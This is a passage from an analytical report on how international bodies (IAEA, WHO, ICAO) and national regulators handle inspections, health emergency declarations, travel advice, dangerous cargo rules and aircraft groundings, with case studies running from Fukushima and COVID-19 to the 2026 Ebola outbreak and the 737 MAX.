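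Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The argument has some force, since the agency itself withdrew inspectors for their safety, and a government that expects more bombing has an obvious motive to hide what survived. When Iran made an earlier version of this argument, Grossi replied that it could not make its obligations conditional on the removal of threats. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that no technical reason now prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

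The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025 but did not report the breach to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months later. Farrey (2026), speaking for the same four governments in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, presented the delay as a chance for Iran to cooperate. Twenty-three of the Board's 35 members voted for the referral, and China, Russia and Niger voted against, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In late November inspectors still had no access to the damaged sites, even though a binding duty made Iran's refusal a breach of law.

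### Aircraft accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention gives the country where an aircraft crashed the right and the duty to run the investigation, though it may delegate the work to another country. The countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative. These representatives can visit the site, examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence and take part in reading the flight recorders. They can comment on the draft report, usually within 60 days. A country whose citizens died may send an expert, who has fewer rights.

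The annex also lets other countries step in if the country where the crash happened neither investigates nor delegates the investigation. The country of registry can ask to take over first, followed in order by the countries of the operator, designer and manufacturer. If the requesting country gets no reply within 30 days, it should begin its own investigation with whatever information it has. A government can defeat this rule by refusing the request, or by opening an investigation and moving slowly.

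Iran's air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board, and Iran investigated the crash. Annex 13 requires investigators to read the recorders without delay, and a country without the equipment should use another country's. Iran lacked the equipment and asked the United States and France to supply it. In March its representative told the ICAO Council that the recorders would go abroad within two weeks, but the pandemic then disrupted travel. French investigators read them in Paris on 20 July, 194 days after the crash.

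Iran's final report, in March 2021, blamed a missile crew that had misaligned its launcher and mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. Ukraine rejected the report as incomplete, as did Canada, which lost 55 citizens. Both countries' representatives had been able to question the findings, but Iran's military held most of the evidence about why the crew fired.

The same rules worked much faster when the investigating country was not the suspect. An Azerbaijani airliner crashed in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024, apparently damaged by Russian air defences. Within a week, Kazakhstan sent the flight recorders to Brazil, where the aircraft was designed.

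### What outsiders could measure without permission

Outsiders learned something in all five cases without the help of the government in control.

| Case | Delay | What outsiders could establish | What they still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | 32 days to the level 7 rating | Approximate size of the release | Condition of the reactors and fuel pools |
| Wuhan | 47 days from the first news to the joint mission | Genome of the virus, once published, and a rough size of the outbreak | Records of early patients, details of animals on sale, laboratory records |
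| PS752 | 194 days to the reading of the recorders | A missile had hit the aircraft | Why the crew fired |
| Zaporizhzhia | 181 days to the first visit | Visible damage to buildings | State of the safety systems and the staff |
| Iran | Nearly 18 months, without access to the damaged sites | Damage and traffic at the sites | Amount and location of the uranium |

Outside evidence had the most effect after the loss of PS752. Iranian officials first blamed a technical fault. On 9 January Canada's prime minister said that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile, and journalists verified a video that appeared to show the impact. Iran admitted shooting down the plane on 11 January, three days after the crash. Whether a missile had hit the plane was a yes-or-no question, and people outside the government's control had filmed evidence.

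Fallout also gives outsiders a good measure of an accident's scale. In late March 2011 Austria's weather service used readings from the global network that listens for nuclear tests to estimate the Fukushima release. Its estimate for iodine-131, about a fifth of Chernobyl's release, was already enough for a level 7 rating, which Japan adopted almost three weeks later. Outsiders were less reliable about the plant itself. On 16 March the head of the US nuclear regulator told Congress that one of the spent fuel pools had lost its water, but later inspections showed that it had not.

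By 17 January 2020, China had confirmed 41 cases of the new coronavirus, and three infected travellers from Wuhan had turned up in Thailand and Japan. Researchers at Imperial College London used those three cases and the number of people who normally flew out of Wuhan to estimate that about 1,700 people in the city had fallen ill by 12 January. The plausible range ran from 427, ten times the official count, to 4,471.

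Satellite images revealed much less in Iran. They showed damaged buildings at Natanz and regular vehicle traffic near the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The IAEA could not tell from them the purpose of the activity at the bombed enrichment plants. Satellites cannot detect uranium in a tunnel, so Iran kept almost complete control of information about the stockpile, which was the most important thing to verify.

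Genetic sequences lie somewhere in between, because they are easy to copy once someone shares them. After a Chinese scientist and an Australian colleague published the first genome on 11 January 2020, laboratories abroad could build tests without a sample from China, and the WHO published a German test two days later. But to investigate the origin of the virus, outsiders needed sequences that only Chinese institutions held. In March 2023 foreign scientists came across some of these in a shared database, from swabs that Chinese researchers had taken at the Huanan market in early 2020. Some contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can carry similar viruses. The foreign scientists contacted the Chinese team, and the data soon disappeared from the database.

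## Declaring a health emergency and advising states

The WHO Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) before anyone has finished checking the facts of an outbreak. The Director-General alone decides whether to declare one and what to advise governments to do, without a vote by states. Yet the time from the first report to the declaration has ranged from 12 to 350 days.

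### The definition

Under Article 1 of the IHR, a PHEIC is an event that meets three conditions:

1. It is extraordinary.
2. It is a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease.
3. It may require a coordinated international response.

The regulations do not define "extraordinary" and set no minimum number of cases or deaths. The second condition requires only a risk of international spread, so the disease need not have crossed a border yet. An official could therefore declare early on thin evidence, or could often justify waiting by arguing that the event was not yet extraordinary.

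### The procedure

Articles 12, 48 and 49 set out the steps:

1. The Director-General forms a preliminary view that a PHEIC is occurring, using the information received, "in particular" from the affected state.
2. The Director-General consults the affected state about this view.
3. If the state agrees, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a panel of experts, what temporary recommendations to issue. These are non-binding advice to governments.
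4. If the two sides do not agree within 48 hours, the committee also gives its views on whether the event is a PHEIC. The state may put its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement in order to do so.
5. The Director-General makes the final determination.
6. The Director-General sends all states the decision and any recommendations, with the supporting evidence and the committee's membership and views, and then makes the decision and the recommendations public.

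The committee's members do not represent governments. The Director-General chooses them, mostly from a roster of experts. Every state can have one expert appointed to the roster, and at least one committee member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. Meetings can take place by video or email. In slides on the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, WHO (2023) describes virtual meetings and a shared website where staff upload documents for the members.

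The committee's advice is only one of five things the Director-General must consider. The others are information from the affected state, the Annex 2 notification test, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risk to health, the risk of international spread and the risk to international traffic.

No one therefore has a formal veto. An affected state that objects can delay the decision by 48 hours, plus the time the committee needs to meet. The state's greater power is over information, because the Director-General depends on it for case numbers and laboratory results.

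Governments probably accepted this arrangement because a declaration obliges them to do very little. It brings attention, can help raise money and lets the WHO issue temporary recommendations, but it does not close an airport or release a vaccine. States that guard their sovereignty would be less likely to let one official impose binding measures on them.

### The pandemic emergency

Amendments to the IHR that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It is a PHEIC that a communicable disease has caused and that meets four more conditions:

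- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of those states' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure, after finding that the event is a PHEIC. This new level does not let the WHO order anything. It would matter more under the Pandemic Agreement, which provides for manufacturers to set aside part of their vaccine production for the WHO in a pandemic emergency, but this provision depends on rules for sharing pathogens that are still unfinished. States that rejected the amendments have not accepted the new level.

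Governments rejected a proposed "early action alert", a lower level for events that need WHO advice but are not PHEICs. The choice is still between declaring a PHEIC and raising no formal alarm, which has made some committees reluctant to advise a declaration.

### The record

Directors-General have declared nine PHEICs since the current regulations took effect in 2007. The times in the table start when the WHO first received a report of the event, from a government or another source.

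| Event | First report to the WHO | PHEIC declared | Interval | Emergency Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 days | Met the same day and agreed |
| Polio | No single first report | 5 May 2014 | Not applicable | Agreed at its first meeting |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | Agreed at its first meeting |
| Zika and birth defects | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 days | Agreed at its first meeting |
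| Ebola, eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days | Advised against it three times, then agreed |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | Split, then agreed |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days | Advised against it, then split |
| Mpox, new strain | No single first report | 14 August 2024 | About nine months from the WHO's first bulletin on the outbreak | Agreed at its first meeting |
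| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days | Met two days later and agreed |

The median of the seven measurable intervals between first report and declaration is 77 days, but some intervals depend on what counts as the first report. Mexico told the WHO's regional office about an outbreak of respiratory disease on 12 April 2009, before laboratories had linked it to the new influenza virus. Counting from the American notification of 18 April makes that interval only seven days. The Zika interval starts with Brazil's report of a rise in babies born with small heads. It would be about nine months if it started when Brazilian laboratories identified the virus.

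The table also leaves out cases in which the WHO considered declaring an emergency and did not. The committee on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that spreads from camels to people, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never advised a declaration.

### The charge of false alarm

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, made the first declaration in April 2009, over a new H1N1 influenza virus that had appeared in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June she also raised the alert on the WHO's separate influenza scale to phase 6, the highest, which meant a pandemic had begun. The phase change had the larger practical effect because some governments' contracts with vaccine makers took effect when the WHO announced a pandemic.

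Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and governments were left with vaccine they didn't need. France, for example, ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. In 2010, after holding hearings, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat. The *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported the same year that scientists who had helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on stockpiling influenza drugs had been paid by the drugs' manufacturers. Critics also objected that the WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a web page about pandemics shortly before it announced one, and that it had kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret.

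The WHO replied that its formal definition concerned the spread of a new virus, not its severity, and had never included the words on the web page. It said it had kept the names secret to protect the members from commercial pressure. Chan wrote to the journal that commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second". On the day she declared phase 6, she had said she expected the pandemic to be moderate in severity.

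In 2011, an outside committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the WHO's handling of the pandemic and found no evidence of malfeasance. But it criticised the secrecy, and the phases for being too complicated and leaving out severity.

The charge is weak against the PHEIC declaration, because on 25 April the WHO knew of a new virus in two countries and of severe pneumonia in young adults in Mexico, which was enough to meet all three conditions. The charge is stronger against phase 6, because governments had tied large purchases to a scale that measured only spread and could not distinguish a mild pandemic from a deadly one.

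Critics also tended to understate the harm. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010, but a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range roughly 150,000 to 575,000). Most of the dead were under 65, whereas seasonal influenza mainly kills older people.

Keeping the committee members' names secret made the dispute worse because outsiders could not check their interests. The WHO has since published the names. The episode may also have made WHO officials more cautious the next time, although the documents from 2014 point to other worries too.

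### Why some declarations took months

The West African Ebola epidemic had killed more than 900 people by the time Chan declared it a PHEIC on 8 August 2014. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating many of the patients, had said in June that the epidemic was out of control. In an internal document from the same month, which the Associated Press obtained in 2015, WHO staff advised that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, could look like "a hostile act" to the affected countries. They feared for the countries' economies and for the WHO's working relations with their governments. The WHO asked a panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, to assess its response, and the panel concluded in 2015 that the delay in declaring an emergency was unjustifiable.

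The affected governments had no veto in 2014, but WHO officials weighed what they expected those governments to think. No formal rule would have prevented this. The 48-hour limit starts only when the Director-General opens a consultation, and Margaret Chan, who held the post, could avoid a disagreement by not consulting the governments.

In the Ebola outbreak of 2018-19, the committee itself was the main obstacle to a declaration. It met in October 2018 and in April and June 2019, and each time advised against one. By June the virus had crossed the border into Uganda. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, told reporters that there was nothing to gain by declaring and potentially a lot to lose. The members feared that other countries would close their borders and stop flights, which would damage the region's economy and make the response harder.

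Their fear was reasonable, but the definition covers only whether an event is an emergency, not whether declaring one would help. On 14 July health officials confirmed a case in Goma, a city of about two million people on the Rwandan border. Three days later, at its fourth meeting, the committee changed its advice, and Tedros, who had succeeded Chan as Director-General, declared a PHEIC. He ended it in June 2020, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*.

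The committee first met over COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, when China had reported 557 cases and 17 deaths. Members were almost evenly divided. Some thought it was too early to declare a PHEIC, given how few cases had appeared abroad and the measures China was taking. Tedros asked them to meet again the next day, after Chinese officials had given them more information, but they were still divided, and he didn't declare one. The committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. It met again on 30 January, when there were nearly 8,000 cases and the virus had spread between people in four countries outside China. Almost every member was now in favour, and Tedros declared a PHEIC that evening.

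Tedros could have declared an emergency on 22 or 23 January without the committee's support. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the WHO's handling of COVID-19 in 2021, thought the outbreak had probably met the definition by the 22nd. The panel was more critical of February 2020, which it called a lost month because most governments did little even though the WHO had raised its highest alarm. The extra week before the declaration probably mattered less than the four weeks of inaction after it.

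Tedros overruled the mpox committee in 2022. It had advised against a declaration in June, and when it met again on 21 July it could not reach consensus. By his account, nine members were against and six in favour. Opponents pointed out that few people had died and that a declaration might stigmatise men who have sex with men, who made up most of the cases. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 23 July, when the WHO knew of more than 16,000 cases in about 75 countries. No one had the power to block the declaration, and governments did not challenge his authority to make it.

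### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

The 2026 epidemic began in Ituri, a province in the eastern DRC where armed groups were fighting. The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the more common Ebola virus. There is no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo.

The dates come mainly from the first bulletin on the outbreak, which WHO (2026) dated to 16 May:

- 24 April: the first known patient, a health worker, fell ill.
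- 5 May: the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality. Four health workers had died within four days.
- 13 May: a rapid response team investigated in two health zones.
- 15 May: the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus, and the DRC and Uganda both announced outbreaks.
- 16 May: Uganda confirmed a second case in its capital, Kampala, with no apparent link to the first.
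- 17 May: Tedros declared a PHEIC.
- 19 May: the Emergency Committee met.
- 22 May: Tedros issued temporary recommendations.

Identifying the disease took ten of the 12 days between the alert and the declaration. A laboratory in Ituri had tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, which does not detect the Bundibugyo virus, and every result was negative. The declaration came two days after the Kinshasa laboratory identified the virus.

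In WHO's formal statement of 17 May, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros addressed each of the three conditions. He called the event extraordinary because there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths but only eight confirmed cases in Ituri, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than anyone had detected. The virus had already reached Uganda, and the response needed international coordination. He decided that the event was not a pandemic emergency but did not explain why. WHO rated the global risk as low, so the epidemic probably did not meet the first of the four extra conditions for a pandemic emergency.

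Tedros told journalists on 20 May that he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). He said he had consulted both health ministers and that the situation needed urgent action.

The statement cites Article 12, paragraph 2, under which the committee advises on recommendations if the Director-General and the affected states agree that there is a PHEIC. Under paragraph 3, the committee considers whether there is a PHEIC only if the Director-General and the states disagree. On this reading, the Director-General did not need to ask the committee first because the DRC and Uganda agreed that there was one.

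One argument against declaring a PHEIC before the committee meets is that paragraph 4 lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" in making that determination, which is hard to do before the committee has given any. Tedros asked the committee to consider the question after he had made the declaration, and on 19 May it agreed with him. If it had disagreed, he would have had to choose between withdrawing the declaration after two days and keeping it against the committee's advice.

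The original 2005 text had almost the same wording, so earlier Directors-General could probably have used the shortcut too, but they chose to consult a committee first. The shortcut also requires the affected state to agree that there is an emergency, so Tedros could have used it in January 2020 only if China had agreed.

Acting quickly led to one visible mistake. The original statement included a confirmed case in a traveller who had returned from Ituri to Kinshasa, a city of well over 10 million people. The WHO corrected the text after a second test was negative. The error did not affect the decision, because the two cases in Kampala were enough to show international spread. The WHO also did not wait for paperwork. On 16 May its staff were still following up with both countries about their official notifications under the IHR.

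Later assessments found that the most serious delay came before the alarm. In its next bulletin, WHO (2026) described a "critical four-week detection gap" between the first patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, and suggested that health workers had not suspected Ebola because other diseases with similar symptoms were circulating. The committee met again on 18 August. Tedros agreed with its advice and found that the epidemic in the DRC remained a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In a summary of the same report, WHO said members praised Uganda's rapid control of the virus but considered its growth in the DRC to be "of grave concern".

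By the committee's third meeting, on 17 November, there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight provinces of the DRC, according to the opening remarks (WHO, 2026). It had become the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, after the West African one, despite the fastest declaration so far. A declaration can bring money and staff, but it cannot make a war zone safe for the people tracing infections or provide a vaccine when none exists.

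### Temporary recommendations

The Director-General can issue temporary recommendations only after declaring a PHEIC and asking the committee for its views. Tedros therefore published provisional "WHO advice" on 17 May and replaced it with formal recommendations five days later.

The formal recommendations in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) differed by risk, with one set for the DRC and Uganda, another for countries that border them and a third for all other countries. The DRC and Uganda were to screen departing travellers, monitor each contact of a patient for 21 days and report cases to the WHO daily. Neighbouring countries were to prepare laboratories and investigate any suspected case within 24 hours. The rest were to inform travellers and be ready to detect patients. Every state was to report to the WHO each quarter on what it had done.

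Under Article 15, as set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), temporary recommendations expire automatically after three months. The Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time, but they may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration to which they relate.

This is a useful safeguard because an emergency measure lapses unless someone acts to keep it, but in practice the WHO has stretched the time limit. The polio recommendations date from May 2014, so on a plain reading they should have ended with the Assembly of May 2015. Tedros extended them again in May 2026 after the committee's 45th meeting, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency status* (2026).

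The 2026 Ebola recommendations had the opposite problem, with short gaps between one set and the next. Those of 22 May were due to expire on 22 August, but Tedros did not issue the next set until the 24th, six days after the committee met. The new set, which appears in allAfrica's *Second Meeting of the Ihr Emergency Committee* (2026), was more detailed and added requests to speed up visas and customs clearance for foreign responders and their supplies. WHO (2026) announced a further update on 27 November, three days after the August set was due to expire. The gaps probably did no harm, since the advice was not binding, but a binding order with the same expiry rule would have lapsed during them.

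### Whether governments follow the advice

The WHO usually advises countries against general bans on travel or trade during a PHEIC, but many governments impose them anyway. Article 43 of the IHR allows a state to go further than the WHO advises if its measures are based on scientific principles and the available evidence, and are no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives. A state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must tell the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. The WHO can then ask it to reconsider, but there is no penalty for refusing.

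On 8 August 2014 Chan recommended that states impose no general ban on travel or trade with the countries affected by Ebola. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare found in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2017) that 58 states had exceeded or disregarded the advice. Of these, 43 had barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission. The states that imposed restrictions included rich countries with strong health systems. Australia stopped processing visas from the three worst-affected countries in October 2014, and Canada took a similar step days later.

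Compliance was worse in 2020. When Tedros declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January, he said there was no reason for measures that unnecessarily interfered with travel and trade. The next day the United States announced that it would refuse entry to most foreigners who had been in China in the previous two weeks. By 7 February the WHO had identified 72 states with travel restrictions, but only 23 of them had officially reported the restrictions. By late April every destination that the UN's tourism agency tracked had some travel restriction.

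Governments that restricted travel against WHO advice were not necessarily wrong. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) used a model to estimate that closing Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, but reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. It also found that cutting 90% of travel to and from China would have had a modest effect unless countries also reduced transmission at home. Restrictions could help a government that used the extra time to prepare, which is a stronger case for them than the WHO allowed for in January 2020.

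Governments also have political reasons to close borders. A minister who keeps the border open gets the blame if an infected traveller arrives, while most of the harm from closing it falls on people abroad who cannot vote in that country. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop has argued that the 2014 declaration prompted some governments to impose barriers because it signalled danger to their voters more effectively than it conveyed the WHO's advice. If she is right, the 2019 committee's worry about the effects of a declaration was at least partly justified.

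In a statement on 17 May 2026, Tedros advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. He said that such measures came from fear and had "no basis in science", and warned that they push people towards unmonitored crossings, harm local economies and obstruct the response. The formal recommendations of 22 May were milder, and said only that suspending flights and refusing entry were not recommended at the time. They also asked every state to report any such measure. Four days later the WHO added a technical note for countries without a land border with the affected areas, *Implementation of border health and international travel-related temporary recommendations* (2026).

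Within three weeks the United States was restricting entry for people who had recently been in the affected countries and urging European governments to do the same before the football World Cup (The Straits Times, *US urges Ebola travel bans amid World Cup*, 2026). In May the EU's disease control agency had judged the likelihood of infection for people living in Europe to be very low (ECDC, *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026). By 10 June there were more than 600 confirmed cases. Health authorities said that travel restrictions, insecurity and a shortage of resources were hampering the response (Africanews, *U.S. calls for stricter travel controls as Ebola cases exceed 600*, 2026).

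Tedros visited Kampala on 8 June and asked governments to reconsider their restrictions on Uganda. He argued that the country was reporting openly and that the measures hurt its economy but did little to stop the disease, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026).

Uganda did not follow the advice either. It closed its border with the DRC, and The Jerusalem Post reported that Tedros asked it to reconsider. Uganda nevertheless controlled its outbreak well. It had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, and 15 of the 20 had caught the virus in the DRC. The WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declared the outbreak over on 27 August and credited testing, contact tracing, isolation and early care, according to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026). It is hard to tell whether the border closure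 helped, because Uganda took the other measures at the same time.

In October Uganda went further and barred anyone who had been in the DRC from passing through the country. Two such travellers had passed through Uganda and tested positive on arrival, one in Kenya and one in Nigeria, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). Euronews' *Ebola* (2026) reported that doctors evacuated the patient in Nigeria to Europe. These cases suggest that ordinary travel was spreading the virus, which WHO's exit screening was meant to prevent. Uganda's health ministry also warned that it would prosecute people who entered by unauthorised routes. In May Tedros had given the risk of such crossings as a reason to keep borders open.

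## Stopping a dangerous cargo or aircraft in use

ICAO has no power to ground dangerous aircraft and gives no orders to airlines. According to *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (Global Issues, 2021), a republished UN explainer, ICAO "is not a global regulator" and cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route.

Airlines stop carrying dangerous cargo and flying dangerous aircraft far more reliably than governments follow the WHO's travel advice. The ICAO Council can restrict a cargo by amending a technical manual that states have agreed to apply. To ground an aircraft type, one national or regional authority issues an airworthiness directive or a similar order, and other authorities copy it.

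### How ICAO restricts a cargo

Annex 18 to the Chicago Convention covers dangerous goods, such as explosives, flammable liquids and batteries. Most of the detail is in a manual, the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air, which ICAO reissues every two years. The manual lists which goods may fly, on which kind of aircraft, in what quantity and in what packaging. Annex 18 requires every state to take the measures needed to achieve compliance with the manual, including any amendment ICAO publishes while an edition is in force.

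Governments therefore accepted the general duty once, in the annex, and left the details to a document that the Council can change without asking them again. Amending an annex takes much longer. An amendment to the Technical Instructions normally passes through four steps:

1. The Dangerous Goods Panel, made up of specialists whom states and industry bodies nominate, studies the risk and makes a recommendation.
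2. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of 19 technical experts whom the Council appoints, reviews the recommendation and may revise it. Its members act as independent experts, not as delegates of their governments.
3. The Council votes. It had 36 members when it made both of the battery decisions described below, so 19 votes were enough.
4. ICAO sends the amendment to its member states, which enforce it through national law.

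No single state can block any of these steps. A state that disagrees can adopt different rules at home, but it must tell ICAO, which publishes the difference.

### Battery cargo in passenger aircraft

An overheating lithium-ion cell can ignite the cells around it and release flammable gas. In April 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration packed 5,000 rechargeable cells into a cargo container and set off a fire. Tests indicated that a fire in densely packed batteries could overwhelm the fire protection in an aircraft's hold, according to ICAO's *New and Emerging Activities*.

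Two cargo planes carrying lithium batteries had already caught fire and crashed, killing both pilots each time. Investigators traced the fire on the first, a UPS plane that crashed in Dubai on 3 September 2010, to a load containing the batteries. The second, an Asiana plane, crashed off South Korea in July 2011, and investigators could not establish what had started the fire.

ICAO's procedure did not give the first group of experts a veto. In October 2015 the Dangerous Goods Panel considered banning the cargo from passenger aircraft but declined to recommend it. The Air Navigation Commission, which also had advice from ICAO's panels on flight operations and airworthiness, supported a ban in January 2016. The Council voted for it on 22 February, and it took effect 39 days later, on 1 April.

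The ban applies to lithium-ion batteries packed on their own, but not to those packed with equipment or installed in it, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *ICAO Bans Bulk Shipments of Lithium Batteries as Cargo on Passenger Aircraft* (2016). It also excludes cargo aircraft, the only kind on which people had died. The largest pilots' union in the United States and Canada objected that cargo airlines carried most of the lithium batteries shipped to North America, as AIN's *ICAO Bans Lithium-ion Battery Shipments by Passenger Airlines* (2016) reported. Cargo aircraft did get a new limit on how much charge the batteries could hold.

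Lowy (2016), in *UN panel agrees to ban battery shipments on airliners*, wrote that the decision was not binding but that most countries follow ICAO's standards. This understates the duty in Annex 18 but describes enforcement fairly, because ICAO cannot punish a state that ignores an amendment. The United States had pressed for the ban but did not apply it to domestic flights until March 2019, almost three years after the ban took effect.

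ICAO (2016) called the ban interim and expected a new packaging standard by 2018. Ten years later the ban is still in force. The WHO's temporary recommendations lapse unless someone renews them, whereas this ban stays until the Council votes to remove it. That is safer if the danger persists, but it means those who want the ban lifted must prove that the cargo is safe.

### Power banks

On 28 January 2025, a fire destroyed an Air Busan airliner waiting to depart from Gimhae airport in South Korea. All 176 people on board escaped. The fire probably started with a short circuit in a lithium-ion battery in an overhead compartment, according to ICAO's *Information Related to Addendum No. 1 to the 2025-2026 Edition*.

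South Korea barred passengers from putting power banks in overhead bins from 1 March, 32 days after the fire. Other authorities and airlines in the region soon followed (*Passengers limited to two power banks under new ICAO rules*, Busselton Dunsborough Times, 2026). The hazard was not new, as the same newspaper cited an FAA count of 555 verified lithium battery incidents between March 2006 and February 2026.

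ICAO took more than a year. Its Assembly discussed battery fires at its session in September and October 2025, and the Dangerous Goods Panel met from 6 to 10 October. The Air Navigation Commission then endorsed the panel's advice "with some revisions", according to ICAO's *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation*. Eight days after the panel's meeting, a battery caught fire in an overhead bin on an Air China flight, which diverted to Shanghai.

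The Council approved the limits on 27 March 2026, and they applied the same day. ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2026) limits passengers to two power banks each and bans recharging them on board. ICAO also recommends that passengers not use them to charge other devices. Crew may still carry power banks that they need for their work.

The restrictions could take effect immediately partly because airlines had warning. IATA, the airlines' trade association, publishes the dangerous goods manual that most of them use, and its *Guidance to operators power banks* included a draft of ICAO's text. Many airlines had already adopted similar limits, according to CAPA's *ICAO adopts new restrictions on lithium battery power banks* (2026).

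| Step | Battery cargo | Power banks |
|---|---|---|
| Fire that raised the alarm | 3 September 2010 | 28 January 2025 |
| Dangerous Goods Panel met | 19–30 October 2015 | 6–10 October 2025 |
| Council voted | 22 February 2016 | 27 March 2026 |
| In force | 1 April 2016 | 27 March 2026 |
| Panel's meeting to vote | 115 days | 168 days |
| Vote to entry into force | 39 days | 0 days |
| Fire to entry into force | About 5 years 7 months | About 14 months |

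The time between the vote and entry into force therefore makes ICAO look faster than it was. The Council can change the rules for 193 states in an afternoon, but in both cases it waited months for its experts and its own meeting schedule. Meanwhile, airlines and national regulators acted on their own. By the spring of 2015, for instance, three large American airlines had stopped accepting bulk shipments of lithium-ion batteries. The Council's votes mainly extended restrictions that the more cautious airlines and regulators had already adopted.

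### How one authority grounds an aircraft everywhere

An airworthiness directive binds anyone who operates an aircraft of the affected type under the issuing authority's jurisdiction. *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), states that no one may operate such an aircraft except as the directive requires. Few directives stop flights altogether.

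The aviation authority of the country where the aircraft was designed (the state of design) normally acts first, because it approved the design and has the best access to the manufacturer. Other authorities then adopt its directive or write their own. They don't have to wait, though, because each country controls the aircraft on its own register and decides who may fly in its airspace.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator for the country where the aircraft was designed, issued an emergency directive, and other regulators adopted it. The directive required airlines to add instructions to the flight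 manual for recognising and countering the problem, but it left the software unchanged.

The second crash came less than five months after the first, and this time the others did not wait for the FAA:

- 10 March 2019. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, at 8:44 a.m. local time, killing all 157 people on board. The airline stopped flying its other four.
- 11 March. China told its airlines to stop flying the MAX by 6 p.m. Beijing time, about 28 hours after the crash. Its regulator pointed out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after takeoff, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). Indonesia followed that day. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) informed other authorities that it had received no data on which to draw conclusions or act.
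- 12 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain, India and others suspended flights. So did Fiji, although it normally relies on foreign authorities for such decisions. EASA's suspension took effect at 19:00 UTC, about 61 hours after the crash. That day the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft", as The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) recorded.
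- 13 March. Canada grounded the MAX, citing new data, a day after its transport minister had said he would fly on one. President Trump announced the American grounding a few hours later, about 85 hours after the crash.
- 14 to 18 March. Japan, Russia, Mexico and others followed. By the 18th all 387 aircraft in service were on the ground.

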